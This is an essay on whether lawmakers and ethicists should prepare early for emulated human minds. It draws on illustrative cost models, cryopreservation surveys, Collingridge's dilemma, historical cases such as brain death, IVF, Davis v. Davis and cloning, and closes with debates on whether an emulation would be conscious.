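Somebody would have to prepare several things before the first emulated person exists, including a list of private memories. If a company asked a court for permission to delete her, the judge would need some idea of what she is and some rule to apply. Philosophers and legislators could supply both, but they would probably have to start well before the hearing.

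Legislatures are slow even with familiar problems. Recent attempts to update the legal definition of death in the United States have failed, as Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) point out in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*. An emulated person would raise harder questions, and on the fastest timetable one could exist within about a year of AGI.

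Some early mistakes would be permanent. A laboratory can restart an emulation it has switched off if it saved her current state, but that state takes up several petabytes, and a company short of money might delete it. Scanning destroys the brain, so nobody can repeat a bad scan. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg warns that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations whom people would have a duty to look after. Switching them off might be wrong, and he is unsure whether researchers could store them and try to make a better version. He also asks whether copies of a person would start with equal shares of the original's property, and what an inactive backup would get. A court would have to answer those questions once a company had made a thousand copies.

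Courts could in principle correct other mistakes, but doing so would get harder over time. Suppose the first court treats emulations as company property. Investors then lend money against them, and customers sign ten-year contracts for their work. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how, for technologies in general, people and institutions adjust to a technology and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct later attempts at control. A later court that disagreed with the first would have to take away something that people had paid for in good faith.

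### Warning time and preparation time

Waiting does little harm if the warning time is longer than the time needed to prepare. Suppose preparation takes ten years. One forecaster expects the first emulated person around 2060, after 15 years in which laboratories emulate mice and then monkeys. She can wait until the first mouse emulation works. The forecaster in the earlier example, whose median date was 2090 but who thought AGI might bring emulation suddenly, has more reason to start now.

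The date still matters because early work goes out of date. Its value depends on the chance that a first case arises while the work is still usable, and two forecasts with the same median date can differ widely on that chance.

The following example shows how the two times interact. Its figures are illustrative, and dollars stand in for harms that have no obvious price.

- The chance of a first case is 1% a year. The chance of one within 20 years is therefore P = 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.
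- If nobody has prepared, the loss is L = $1 billion.
- Complete preparation avoids a share s = 30% of that loss.
- Preparation takes N = 10 years and costs C = $20 million.
- A share d = 50% of early work goes out of date before anyone needs it.

A government can start now, or it can wait for a clear sign that human emulation is near. If the sign comes W years ahead, a government that waited will have finished a share W/N of the work when the first emulated person arrives. A government that started early will have finished (1 − d) + W/N, because it can use the warning time to replace what has gone out of date. Neither share can exceed 1. Starting early therefore avoids an extra expected loss of:

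P × s × L × (share finished by starting early − share finished by waiting)

| | One year's warning | More than ten years' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Share finished by starting early | 60% | 100% |
| Share finished by waiting | 10% | 100% |
| Extra loss avoided by starting early | about $27 million | none |
| Extra cost of starting early | $20 million | about $18 million |
| Better choice | Start now | Wait |

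The extra cost is slightly lower in the last column because a government that waits might still have to pay for the full ten years of work later.

With these figures, waiting becomes the better choice once the warning time reaches a little under six and a half years. Even with one year's warning, waiting is better if the yearly chance of a first case is below about 0.7%, if more than 63% of early work goes out of date, or if preparation avoids less than 22% of the loss. It is also better if the loss is halved or the cost is doubled. So people who agree that a first case could come suddenly can still disagree about whether to prepare early.

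The example also assumes that half-finished preparation is worth half as much as finished preparation. This overvalues a half-drafted statute, which may be worth nothing, and undervalues a shared definition, which people can use as soon as they agree on it.

### Who is doing the work

Engineers have mostly left these questions to others. The field's two main technical surveys both leave out the questions that would matter most to a court. Sandberg and Bostrom put aside ethics and personal identity in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues say in the preface to their 2025 survey that they do not examine ethical and social questions, consciousness, or whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality.

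Both omissions were deliberate, and a technical survey doesn't have to cover law. But the technical and legal questions are hard to separate. Zanichelli and colleagues list faster testing of psychiatric treatments among the reasons for building emulations. This raises the question, which a reader put to Schons, of whether a model accurate enough for such experiments would itself deserve protection.

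In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) surveys the ethical issues and how they should affect policy, and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat emulated animals. Material that a laboratory or a judge could use directly, such as a standard consent form, seems scarcer than philosophical writing on the subject. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so even a handful of lawyers who understood the engineering would be a noticeable addition.

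### People who are already paying

Part of the question is already relevant, because some people pay to have their brains preserved after death in the hope of revival. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, preservation organisations report that they have preserved several hundred people worldwide and signed up thousands more. Some organisations cool the body with chemicals that limit ice damage, while others use aldehydes, which link proteins together and stop them from decaying. Freezing and storing a whole body costs more than $200,000, according to Unpublished's *Doctors say there is a 25% chance a frozen brain or body* (2026).

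Many more people say they are interested. Of the 1,487 people surveyed in *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021), 20% expressed interest in signing up and 6% said they had decided to be preserved. The second figure is hard to believe, because 6% of American adults would be about 15 million people, and only thousands have signed up worldwide.

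Some of these customers expect doctors to revive their original bodies rather than emulate them, which many scientists who study freezing doubt will happen. *Structural brain preservation* notes that nobody can yet freeze a large organ such as a heart and revive it. A cardiologist who has signed up anyway writes for AARP, an American organisation for older people, that doctors may be able to preserve a brain as people preserve a photograph, without being able to restart it. If that is right, scanning and emulating the brain looks more plausible than reviving it.

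In October 2025, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues described to 334 US physicians a patient who was preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest and whose brain was shown by tests to be intact down to the synapses and the position of key molecules. The physicians' median estimate was a 25.5% chance that the brain still held a significant amount of the information behind long-term memory and personality, so that revival might be technically possible, even in the distant future. When asked more generally whether preservation could allow some form of revival, 27.9% found it plausible and 47.0% found it implausible.

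The 25.5% figure covers revival by any method and concerns only whether the information survives, so it is not a forecast of emulation. It also does not give the odds for a typical customer, because most people would be in worse condition than the imagined patient. Blood clots form soon after the heart stops, and brain cells begin to break down.

Physicians are not specialists in memory either. The same researchers had earlier surveyed 312 neuroscientists, whose median estimate was a 41% chance that a well-preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. But *How likely is brain preservation to work*, an essay on the results, shows that the answers formed two separate peaks, a sharp disagreement that can't be seen from the median alone. The researchers also have a stake in the subject. One works for a foundation devoted to preservation, and another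 has written a book on why people should abolish death.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the 25.5% with CPR outside hospital, after which 22% of patients survive long enough to be admitted. The comparison is weak because the CPR figure comes from counting actual survivors, and nobody has ever revived a preserved patient. The researchers acknowledge that the two kinds of uncertainty differ.

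The survey is more useful on what physicians would allow. About 71% thought doctors should be able to give dying patients an anticlotting drug purely to improve their preservation. For patients who have chosen assisted dying, 44.3% supported starting preservation before the heart stops, and 28.8% opposed it. As far as the researchers know, no country permits this. They want lawmakers to clarify the rules now so that patients and doctors don't have to guess.

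Whatever the odds of success, these customers can answer questions now that nobody will be able to ask them later. They could state on a form whether they would accept being emulated or only a revival of the body, whether they would want the laboratory to start the program if the scan had gone badly, and how many copies it may make. Such a form would take little effort to prepare. It could also matter sooner than whoever writes it expects, because several hundred preserved people are already in storage, and a laboratory might choose one of them for the first personal emulation.

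### Nordmann's objection

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, thinks much ethical debate about future technology is a mistake. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) argues that it usually goes wrong when a writer says a problem would follow if some technology became possible, then drops the "if" and treats the problem as one that needs attention now. He was writing about nanotechnology, human enhancement and immortality, but sentences about who would own an emulated woman's house can go wrong in the same way.

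Nordmann also regards ethical concern as a scarce resource. People who devote it to implausible futures have less left for present technologies, such as the implanted electrodes that already alter patients' movement and mood. He thinks ethicists would do better to study what is already happening, including whether scientists make honest promises, or to wait. Those who waited for a real problem with nanotechnology eventually found one in the toxicity of nanoparticles.

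The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the concern about speculation is a distraction. If ethicists avoided every speculative scenario, science would advance without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would have to stop. She added that a severe enough outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is very unlikely, and concluded that ethicists should ask where their effort would do the most good.

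Roache's test is right in principle but easy to abuse, because almost any scenario seems worth funding if someone multiplies its small probability by a large enough loss. The worked example above also requires that preparation avoid part of the loss, which is harder to show for more speculative scenarios.

Some of the work on emulation would pass even Nordmann's test. He says people can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by whether it underwrites currently funded research. Eon Systems sought money for its mouse project while telling the public that it had uploaded a fly. Preservation organisations also take money today from people who hope for revival. Nordmann dismisses cryonics, the freezing of the dead, as fringe science, but whether its sellers make honest promises is the sort of question he wants ethicists to ask. The question of how a thousand copies of one person should vote would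 fail his test, because no current research depends on the answer.

Opinions about which futures are credible can also change quickly. In 2006, Nick Bostrom argued that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years because nobody could rule it out, and Nordmann criticised him for it. Most of the AGI forecasts that Sarma and colleagues reviewed in 2026 fall before 2050. Ethicists who had waited until the idea was respectable would have lost much of the time available. But Nordmann also doubted that molecular manufacturing would bring global abundance within 20 to 50 years, and that still looks remote.

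Armin Grunwald, who writes about how to assess new technologies, takes a position between the two. He accepts speculation, but says it should count as exploratory philosophy and never as applied ethics. This distinction would help lawmakers, who may otherwise mistake a thought experiment for advice.

Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, are more favourable to early debate, arguing that it lets people work through basic questions before they become urgent. Ethicists already give advice about situations that may never happen. For example, doctors' options on abortion may depend on who wins the next election, and few people would object to ethicists considering beforehand what doctors ought to do in each case.

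An example from Johnson and Romanis shows how early work can miss its target. The Moral Machine website asked the public whom a driverless car should save in a crash, such as a toddler or an elderly person. But they note that legal cases up to 2023 were mostly about the responsibility of human drivers, so the courts needed answers to a different question first. The website may still prove useful.

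### Collingridge's dilemma and the risk of bad rules

Both sides can quote David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. Supporters of early work stress how hard it is to change things late, while opponents stress how little anyone knows at the start.

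A law written today could easily rest on the wrong concepts. Legislators would probably picture a personal emulation, but Schons expects the first emulated person to be generic. The law might not cover her, and a court could conclude that the legislature had meant to exclude her. Another law might give every copy an equal share of the original's property. An emulation could then take control of the estate by making copies of herself until they outnumbered the other claimants.

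In the worked example with one year's warning, starting early is better by about $7 million, assuming that outdated work is useless but not harmful. If outdated rules added more than about $40 million to the $1 billion loss, waiting would be better.

Supporters of early work can reply that courts will apply some rule anyway. Without a statute on emulations, a judge would probably start from property and contract law, which legislators wrote without emulated people in mind. This is a good argument for giving judges better research they can use, but a weaker one for passing a statute early. A higher court can overrule a bad judgment, whereas a bad statute binds every court until the legislature repeals it.

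Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions where people would discover a mistake quickly and could correct it cheaply, according to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. If they could not tell in advance how much a correction would cost, he advised them to choose options with low fixed costs, so that they would lose less by changing course.

He also listed the signs of a technology that is hard to correct: a long lead time, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the American space shuttle. Human emulation would show all four signs if it needed about $10 billion of microscopes and thousands of chips for each person. Owners who had spent that much would press hard to keep their equipment running.

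Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to take part in decisions about it, but did not explain how to identify them beforehand. This is unusually hard for emulation, because the person with the most at stake does not exist yet. People who have signed up for preservation could speak for some future personal emulations, though they are a small and self-selected group. Nobody has a similar connection to a generic emulation.

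### Present harms and hype

The objection about scarce attention is stronger against legislation than against small drafting projects. A parliament has only so many sitting days, and a bill on emulated people could delay one that would protect patients now. A few philosophers and lawyers drafting a consent form would take up very little of anyone else's time or attention.

Johnson and Romanis add that thinking about future technology can draw attention to present harms. For instance, writers have used the idea of artificial wombs to criticise how doctors already treat pregnant patients. Work on emulation could similarly raise the question of what today's brain tissue donors have agreed to. But this is a side benefit, and anyone mainly concerned with donors' consent could study it directly.

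Nordmann also argues that debating a technology makes it look more real than it is. Those who would welcome it and those who would forbid it both take for granted that it is coming. He cites a 2006 collection of essays on human enhancement, in which the mere presence of contributors who favoured the technology helped convince readers that it was on its way.

Press coverage of the physician survey suggests that Nordmann has a point. The physicians estimated a 25.5% chance that an ideally preserved brain would still hold the necessary information. Unpublished reported this in its headline as a 25% chance that a frozen brain or body could be revived. The headline left out the conditions, much as he describes, although the researchers had stated them clearly and had run the survey partly to encourage better law.

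Still, hype can spread without ethicists' help, as it did when Eon's claim to have uploaded a fly reached millions of people. An agreed definition of "upload" would have made that claim easier to correct. Johnson and Romanis suggest that authors should say plainly what is currently impossible, which many leave out because pressure to publish encourages them to make an issue look urgent. They also warn against asking how society should manage a technology without first asking whether anyone should develop it. Writing a model consent form carries that risk, since the form presupposes that it is acceptable to build the emulation.

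Preparation could even make the first case arrive sooner. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners built extra supply in case demand grew, and demand then grew because consumers adjusted to the supply. A country that passed a welcoming law on emulated people as a precaution might likewise attract the companies that wanted to make them.

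### Work that is easy to revise

Most of these objections apply much more strongly to binding law than to preparation that takes fewer resources. The table lists some options, roughly from easiest to hardest to correct.

| Early work | How it would help | Correcting a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and tests | Reporters and judges could check a claim faster | Publish a new version |
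| Model rules that no legislature has yet adopted | A court or parliament in a hurry would have a draft to start from | Redraft them |
| Consent forms for donors and people who choose preservation | The laboratory would know what the person wanted | Ask them to sign a new form, while they are alive |
| A binding law with an expiry date | Everyone would know the rules for a few years | Let it lapse, or repeal it sooner |
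| A permanent binding law | Everyone would know the rules | Pass another law, against opposition from those who gain by the first |

Consent forms are cheap but need care, because an organisation can't ask members who have died a question that the form left out. It should therefore contact its living members whenever the form changes.

The cheap work can be worthwhile even for people who think a first case is unlikely. Suppose definitions, model rules and consent forms together cost $2 million, take two years, and avoid only 5% of the $1 billion loss. If the other figures are the same as in the earlier example, including one year's warning, starting early avoids an expected loss of about $4.6 million, more than twice what the work costs. Starting early is worthwhile as long as the yearly chance of a first case is above about 0.4%, compared with 0.7% for the full programme. With more than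 two years' warning, this work could wait, except for the consent forms, which people have to sign before they die.

A legislature could also decide in advance which event would make it take up the model rules. If progress is slow, the obvious choice is a mouse emulation that passes independent tests. But on the fastest timetable after AGI, the mouse emulation would come only two to four months before the first emulated person, so the legislature would also need a condition linked to progress in AI. That condition might be met years before anyone scanned a human brain, so it would be safer to use it to start hearings than to bring a statute into force.

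## What earlier medical surprises show about preparing

The case for starting early depends on what share of the harm preparation would prevent. The 5% and 30% in the worked examples were only illustrations, and nobody can measure the real share for emulation in advance. But doctors and judges have several times had to deal with a patient, an embryo or a technique that fitted no legal category. Records of those cases show what earlier thinking the doctors and judges could draw on, how long they took, and who was harmed by the delay.

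### Brain death

Surgeons first transplanted a human heart in December 1967. Patients on ventilators then became possible donors. Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018) describes the doubt that followed about whether the early donors were already dead or whether removing their hearts had killed them.

The difficulty predated transplants. A ventilator could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and French physicians described such patients in 1959. Pope Pius XII had already said in 1957 that only a physician could determine the moment of death, and that doctors need not continue extraordinary treatment indefinitely in hopeless cases.

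American judges had taken a stricter line. In 1957 a car accident killed Hugh Smith at once and left his wife Lucy in a coma for 17 days. The legal question was who had died first, and a petitioner argued that they had died together because neither regained consciousness. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas refused to hear the medical evidence because it considered the matter settled, since anyone still breathing is alive.

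Early in 1968 Henry Beecher, a professor at Harvard Medical School, persuaded the dean to set up a committee. It had ten doctors, a lawyer, a theologian and a historian of science, and it published its report on 5 August, eight months after the transplant. Beecher, Adams and colleagues (1968), in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, proposed that doctors could declare a patient dead on these signs:

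- The patient does not respond to anything, including intense pain.
- The patient makes no movement for at least an hour, and no effort to breathe when a doctor turns off the ventilator for three minutes.
- The patient has no reflexes, and the pupils stay wide in bright light.
- A recording of the brain's electrical activity, if the hospital can make one, is flat for at least ten minutes.

Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later, and to rule out a very low body temperature and sedative drugs.

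The committee could move fast because it did not seek legislation. American courts treated death as a question of fact and relied on doctors to answer it, so a change in medical opinion could change how they ruled. Beecher and colleagues still worried about the old rulings, so they advised doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator. Otherwise, doctors would be turning it off on someone who was legally alive.

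Earlier philosophical work played a small part in this. The report's only listed reference is the Pope's address. Most of the philosophical argument came afterwards, and by 1971 philosophers and theologians were attacking the committee, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Death Committee Called Callous*. Truog argues that the committee could diagnose patients who would never wake up, but that it is less obvious that these patients are dead. Most countries now accept brain death, yet De Georgia finds in *History of brain death as death* that many of the disputes remain open. American states later put definitions of death into statute after all, and recent reformers have failed to update those laws.

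### In vitro fertilisation

People had much more warning of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Researchers in Britain reported the first well-documented success with human eggs in 1970, eight years before the first birth, according to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979).

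The ethical debate began almost at once. In January 1971 the biologist James Watson warned a committee of the US Congress that such research could lead to attempts to clone people. Over the next year and a half, Leon Kass, a biologist and philosopher, and the theologian Paul Ramsey criticised IVF in leading journals, while Robert Edwards, one of the British researchers, defended it. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* called for a moratorium. But between 1975 and mid-1978 very little new ethical writing on IVF appeared, and the debate resumed only after Louise Brown was born in England in July 1978.

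The worked examples assumed that a government would use whatever warning it got, but in this case people stopped preparing about three years before the event. American officials also misjudged the timing. They gave IVF little space in their research guidelines of 1973 to 1975, partly because they thought a successful embryo transfer was unlikely to happen soon.

Their one firm rule hurt researchers and infertile couples, which they may not have intended. From August 1975, the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) could not fund an IVF project until an ethics board had reviewed it, but the department did not appoint the board until September 1977. For two years, nobody could get the required approval. The rule covered only federal money, but Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reported that American research had virtually ceased without that money.

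The Ethics Advisory Board worked quickly once it existed. It held eleven public hearings, received more than 2,000 letters and other submissions, and reported in May 1979, within ten months of the birth. According to the National Academies, the board concluded that a human embryo deserves profound respect but not necessarily the full rights of a person, and that research was acceptable for up to 14 days after fertilisation. According to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, the limit never became American law. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Cloning Human Beings* reported in 1997 that the government still severely restricted its own funding of embryo research and placed few limits on private laboratories.

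Britain started later but got further. Its government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in July 1982, four years after the birth. In its *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), the committee declined to say when life or personhood begins. Its 16 members instead asked how it is right to treat an embryo, a question they could answer without agreeing on what an embryo is.

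They also settled on a 14-day limit for embryo research. At about the fifteenth day, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears. It marks the start of the embryo's development as an individual, and the embryo can't split into identical twins after that. The members admitted that no single biological stage was decisive, but they chose a precise limit because they thought the public needed one. Three of them opposed embryo research altogether. Parliament put the limit into law in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, 12 years after the first IVF birth.

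The legal scholar Cave, in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, judges that the report has stood the test of time. One reason may be that its 14-day limit on embryo research forbade almost nothing that researchers could do when the committee proposed it. In 1979 nobody had reported growing a human embryo even to implantation, which begins at about six days. BioNews' *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* reports that people began to ask whether Parliament should extend the limit when researchers kept embryos alive for 13 days. The rule's long success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a committee can settle a hard question early.

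Britain and the United States had followed the same debate, and the Americans had written rules first. The biggest difference was that British research could continue by default while the committee deliberated, whereas US federal funding stopped until somebody acted. The American debate was also tied to abortion, which made politicians reluctant to act.

### The Rios embryos

Frozen embryos raised a harder question because they could outlast the marriage or the lives of the couple who stored them. In 1981 Elsa Rios of Los Angeles had IVF at a Melbourne hospital. Doctors fertilised three of her eggs with a donor's sperm, transferred one embryo, which she miscarried, and froze the other two. She and her husband Mario died in a plane crash in Chile in April 1983, leaving no instructions. Time's *Do orphaned embryos have legal rights?* reported that hospital officials were stunned to learn that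 the embryos might inherit a million-dollar fortune.

The state of Victoria was better prepared than most places. *Embryos and lettuce* (Santamaria, 1984) says it had set up a committee on IVF in May 1982, 11 months before the crash. BioEdge's *Victoria may reform sperm donor law* says it was the first jurisdiction to regulate artificial reproduction by statute, in 1984. Yet a decision on the two embryos took until December 1987, more than four and a half years after the deaths.

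The question of money was easier to settle. Los Angeles Times' *Legacy of Dead L.A. Couple* reports that a probate commissioner ruled in 1985 that the executors had no say over the embryos and that no child born from them would inherit. The hospital stored the embryos until Victoria's new law barred their destruction, and the state's health minister then told it to offer them to another couple. This was unlikely to lead to a birth. A fertility specialist put the chance at 2% to 3% at most, mainly because freezing methods in 1981 were poor.

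Early law also had a drawback in Victoria. A state law banned embryo research without a committee's approval, and offenders faced up to four years in prison. The law stopped nearly all of Melbourne's IVF research, which was then among the best in the world, and some projects waited 18 months for permission to resume.

The Warnock Committee addressed the same problem in 1984. It recommended that nobody should own an embryo, that a surviving partner should decide what happened to it, and that the storage authority should decide if both partners died or could not agree. It also recommended limiting storage to ten years. These rules would have settled the Rios case quickly, but they came a year too late and applied to another country.

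### Davis v. Davis

The Supreme Court of Tennessee's *Davis v. Davis* (1992) is the most useful record for judging early work. In December 1988 a clinic in Knoxville froze seven embryos for Mary Sue and Junior Davis. The couple signed no consent forms, apparently because the clinic was moving premises and the treatment could not wait until someone found the forms. Two months later Junior Davis filed for divorce, and the couple agreed on everything except the embryos.

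Tennessee had no statute on the subject, although clinics across the country had some 20,000 frozen embryos in storage. Three courts gave three answers:

| Court | Date | How it classed the embryos | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial court | September 1989 | Children | Custody to Mary Sue Davis |
| Court of Appeals | September 1990 | Something in which the couple shared an interest | Joint control |
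| Supreme Court | June 1992 | Neither persons nor property | Junior Davis could prevent their use |

The trial judge treated the embryos as children, the nearest existing legal category. After a French geneticist testified that they were "tiny persons", the judge applied the usual test for custody disputes, the best interests of the child. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Gives Estranged Wife Custody of Embryos* reports that he relied on a Florida decision about the reliability of DNA profiling, which had nothing to do with embryos. The Supreme Court of Tennessee later said that his ruling would doubtless have outlawed IVF programmes in the state.

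The same court acknowledged that it had drawn on earlier thinking. With no statute or precedent to follow, the judges turned to the law journals, where scholars had proposed about half a dozen rules: use or donate every embryo, discard them all, let the woman decide, divide them equally, or give a veto to whoever did not want to be a parent. The judges rejected all of these as too simple. They found more help in the ethical standards of the American Fertility Society, an organization of 10,000 fertility specialists. Under those standards, an embryo deserves more respect than other human tissue but less than a person, and the court adopted this as an "interim category".

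The judges based their ruling on the constitutional right to privacy rather than on that category. They said that asking whether the embryos were property was not very helpful, and they took the right to privacy to include both a right to have children and a right not to. By then Mary Sue Davis wanted to donate the embryos to another couple, and the court found that this mattered less than Junior Davis's wish not to become a father. The ethical work had helped the judges avoid two bad answers, but they reached the right one through constitutional law.

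The court's source, the American Fertility Society, also had a stake in the outcome. It had filed a brief in the case, and its members' work depended on embryos not being persons. The people who understand a technology and prepare for it may often be those who earn their living from it. For emulation, they would include people at companies like Eon Systems.

The thinking wasn't very early, either. The passage that the judges quoted dates from June 1990, nine months after the trial judge's ruling and almost 12 years after Louise Brown's birth. Most of the articles they cited appeared between 1986 and 1990. *Davis* is good evidence that it helps to do the thinking before a case reaches the highest court, but it provides little evidence about thinking done before a technology exists. If an emulated person arrived soon after AGI, scholars might have no such interval in which to work.

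The delay harmed the couple. The case lasted three years and four months, and both of them remarried in that time. Experts at the trial had estimated that frozen embryos would remain viable for two years, though other estimates ran to ten, so the embryos may have been useless by the time the judges ruled.

A signed agreement would probably have prevented most of this. The court decided that clinics and couples should presume such agreements valid, and *Davis v. Davis (1992)*, a case summary from Arizona State University, lists this among the ruling's main contributions to later cases. But the judges doubted that couples can foresee how they will feel, so they allowed couples to change an agreement later if both partners consented.

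### Cloning

People had discussed human cloning for three decades when it suddenly looked possible. The biologist Joshua Lederberg published an article on it in 1966, and Watson warned Congress about it in 1971. On 23 February 1997 a British newspaper revealed that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. The next day President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to advise him.

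The commission took 105 days. It could draw on people who had worked on related questions for years, including Kass, who had criticised IVF in 1971, and John Robertson, whose articles the judges in *Davis* cited. The clearest benefit of the earlier debates may be that they produced such specialists. Without them, the commission probably could not have covered the science, law, ethics and several religious traditions in that time.

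Even after thirty years of argument, the commissioners agreed only that trying to clone a child would be wrong at that time because it was too dangerous for the child. They disagreed about the other objections, such as the effect on a child of having the same genes as an older person. In a statement on the ETC Group's site, an advocacy group complained that the commission had "sidestepped all the tough ethical issues". That is a fair description, but a president with a 90-day deadline could use a narrow point on which everyone agreed.

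The commissioners recommended a ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it, worded so that it would not interfere with research on animals or cells. Clinton sent Congress a bill on the day they reported (*Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*, 1997). Congress did not pass it, and a strict ban that the House approved in 2001 did not become law either. At least six other countries, including Britain, Germany and Argentina, had laws against human cloning by June 1997.

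Nobody has since produced a confirmed human clone. The laws may have helped to prevent one, but the danger to the child and the lack of demand could explain the absence just as well, especially since the United States never passed a federal ban. If those were the reasons, legislators in several countries spent time on a rule nobody needed. The bans probably did little direct harm, because they were narrow and prohibited something nobody was doing.

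Some of the public alarm also came from the mistaken belief that a clone would be a copy of a person. The commissioners had to explain that it would be a baby with that person's genes. A personal emulation would be much closer to what people feared in 1997, so a legislator who borrowed the wording of a cloning law would be using language written for a different problem.

### How far the comparison goes

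The table shows how long each response took and who paid in the meantime.

| Episode | Earlier thinking | Time taken | Who bore the cost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain death | A papal address, and court rulings that pointed the other way | 8 months, from first heart transplant to medical criteria | Patients, families, and doctors at legal risk |
| IVF in the United States | Four years of debate, then a pause | 10 months, from first birth to ethics report, with no law afterwards | Researchers and infertile couples |
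| IVF in Britain | The same debate | 12 years, from first birth to Act | Clinics and families without clear rules |
| Rios embryos | A state committee already at work | 4 years 8 months, from deaths to decision | The hospital, and couples who might have used the embryos |
| *Davis v. Davis* | Law journals and professional standards | 3 years 4 months, from divorce filing to final ruling | The Davises |
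| Cloning | Three decades of debate | 105 days, from request to report | Nobody obvious |

The speed of the response seems to have depended more on who had to agree than on how much preparation had been done. The Harvard committee had little to build on and finished in months, while Victoria already had a committee when the Rioses died and still took years. Thirteen people at one university could publish medical criteria on their own authority, but a bill in parliament needed votes from members who were divided on the subject.

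We can't estimate from these episodes how much harm preparation prevents. Nobody has added up the harm the delays caused, and we can't observe how the Tennessee judges would have ruled without ethical standards to read. The closest comparison is between IVF in Britain and in the United States, but the two countries also differed in their politics and courts. The choice of episodes is also biased, because people remember the ones that ended in famous reports and rulings. Cases where legislators prepared for a technology unnecessarily would be much harder to find.

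The most important difference from emulation is that embryos and comatose patients could not speak for themselves. Doctors, spouses and executors spoke for them, and the courts mostly weighed those people's interests. In *Davis* the judges gave the decision to the couple because only they would have to live with the result. An emulated person would also have to live with the result of her case, and she could tell the court what she wanted. That might make her case easier than the Davises' if the judge believed she was conscious.

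The number of embryos in the Knoxville freezer also stayed at seven from the start of the divorce to the ruling three years later. In a dispute over an emulated person, a company with enough computers could make a thousand copies before the first appeal.

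## Consciousness, identity and moral status: what can be settled beforehand

If an emulated woman asked a court to stop her deletion, the judge could not learn from more engineering testimony whether she was conscious, whether she was the same person as the woman who died, or whether deleting her would wrong her. Philosophers have argued about versions of these questions for decades, mostly using imaginary cases. They still disagree, but they have made it much clearer what evidence could and could not help settle them.

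### Whether she is conscious

A being is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be that being, such as how a toothache feels. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Biological theorists think only living things can have it. An accurate emulation copies a brain's organisation but none of its tissue, so the two camps disagree about whether it would be conscious.

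The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, defends functionalism with a thought experiment. Tiny machines replace a patient's neurons one at a time, and each replacement responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did. The patient therefore behaves normally throughout and says that nothing has changed. Chalmers considers what might happen to her consciousness:

- It might vanish suddenly. Replacing one component would then end a full mental life. If that component were large, the machines could replace it in smaller pieces, until the whole difference came down to a single neuron or less. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely.
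- It might fade. Halfway through, she might see only in black and white while insisting that the sunset was as red as ever. She would be badly wrong about her own experience, although she was functioning as well as before.
- It might stay. Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible, and it means that a wholly artificial system can be conscious.

If organisation is what matters, it makes no difference whether engineers reached it gradually or built it from images of a dead brain. But the argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, and that the copy is perfect. It doesn't cover a program that behaves well while its internal activity is badly wrong, and the first human emulations may well be like this. The fly model, for example, found its odour sources with far too many smell cells active.

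John Searle is the best-known opponent of the view that running the right program is enough for a mind. In *Can Computers Think?*, he points out that on this view a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills could have a mind. He also imagines a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following a rulebook, without understanding any of his answers. Chalmers replies that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, so consciousness in silicon is no more mysterious. The beer-can example shows that functionalism has strange consequences, but the biological view has them too, as the case of the patient with the fading sunset shows.

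Integrated information theory, a third position, ties consciousness to how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. On this theory, the program matters much less than the circuits that run it, and ordinary computer chips have the wrong kind of circuits. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, say the theory arguably allows conscious machines only with unconventional hardware, though they think the case for it is weak. Someone who holds the theory could accept that Chalmers's patient stays conscious with artificial neurons in her head, wired like the old ones, but deny that the same network is conscious when running as software in a data centre.

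Even a perfect match in behaviour could not decide between these theories, because they all predict the same behaviour. The rule for updating on evidence shows why:

new odds = old odds × P(behaviour if conscious) / P(behaviour if not conscious)

A perfect copy of the brain's organisation will say "I am conscious" if the original would have said it. Functionalists and biological theorists agree on this, so the statement has a probability of 1 under either view, and hearing it doesn't change the odds that the copy is conscious. A judge who starts out 50% sure that the emulated woman is conscious should still be 50% sure after a year of talking to her.

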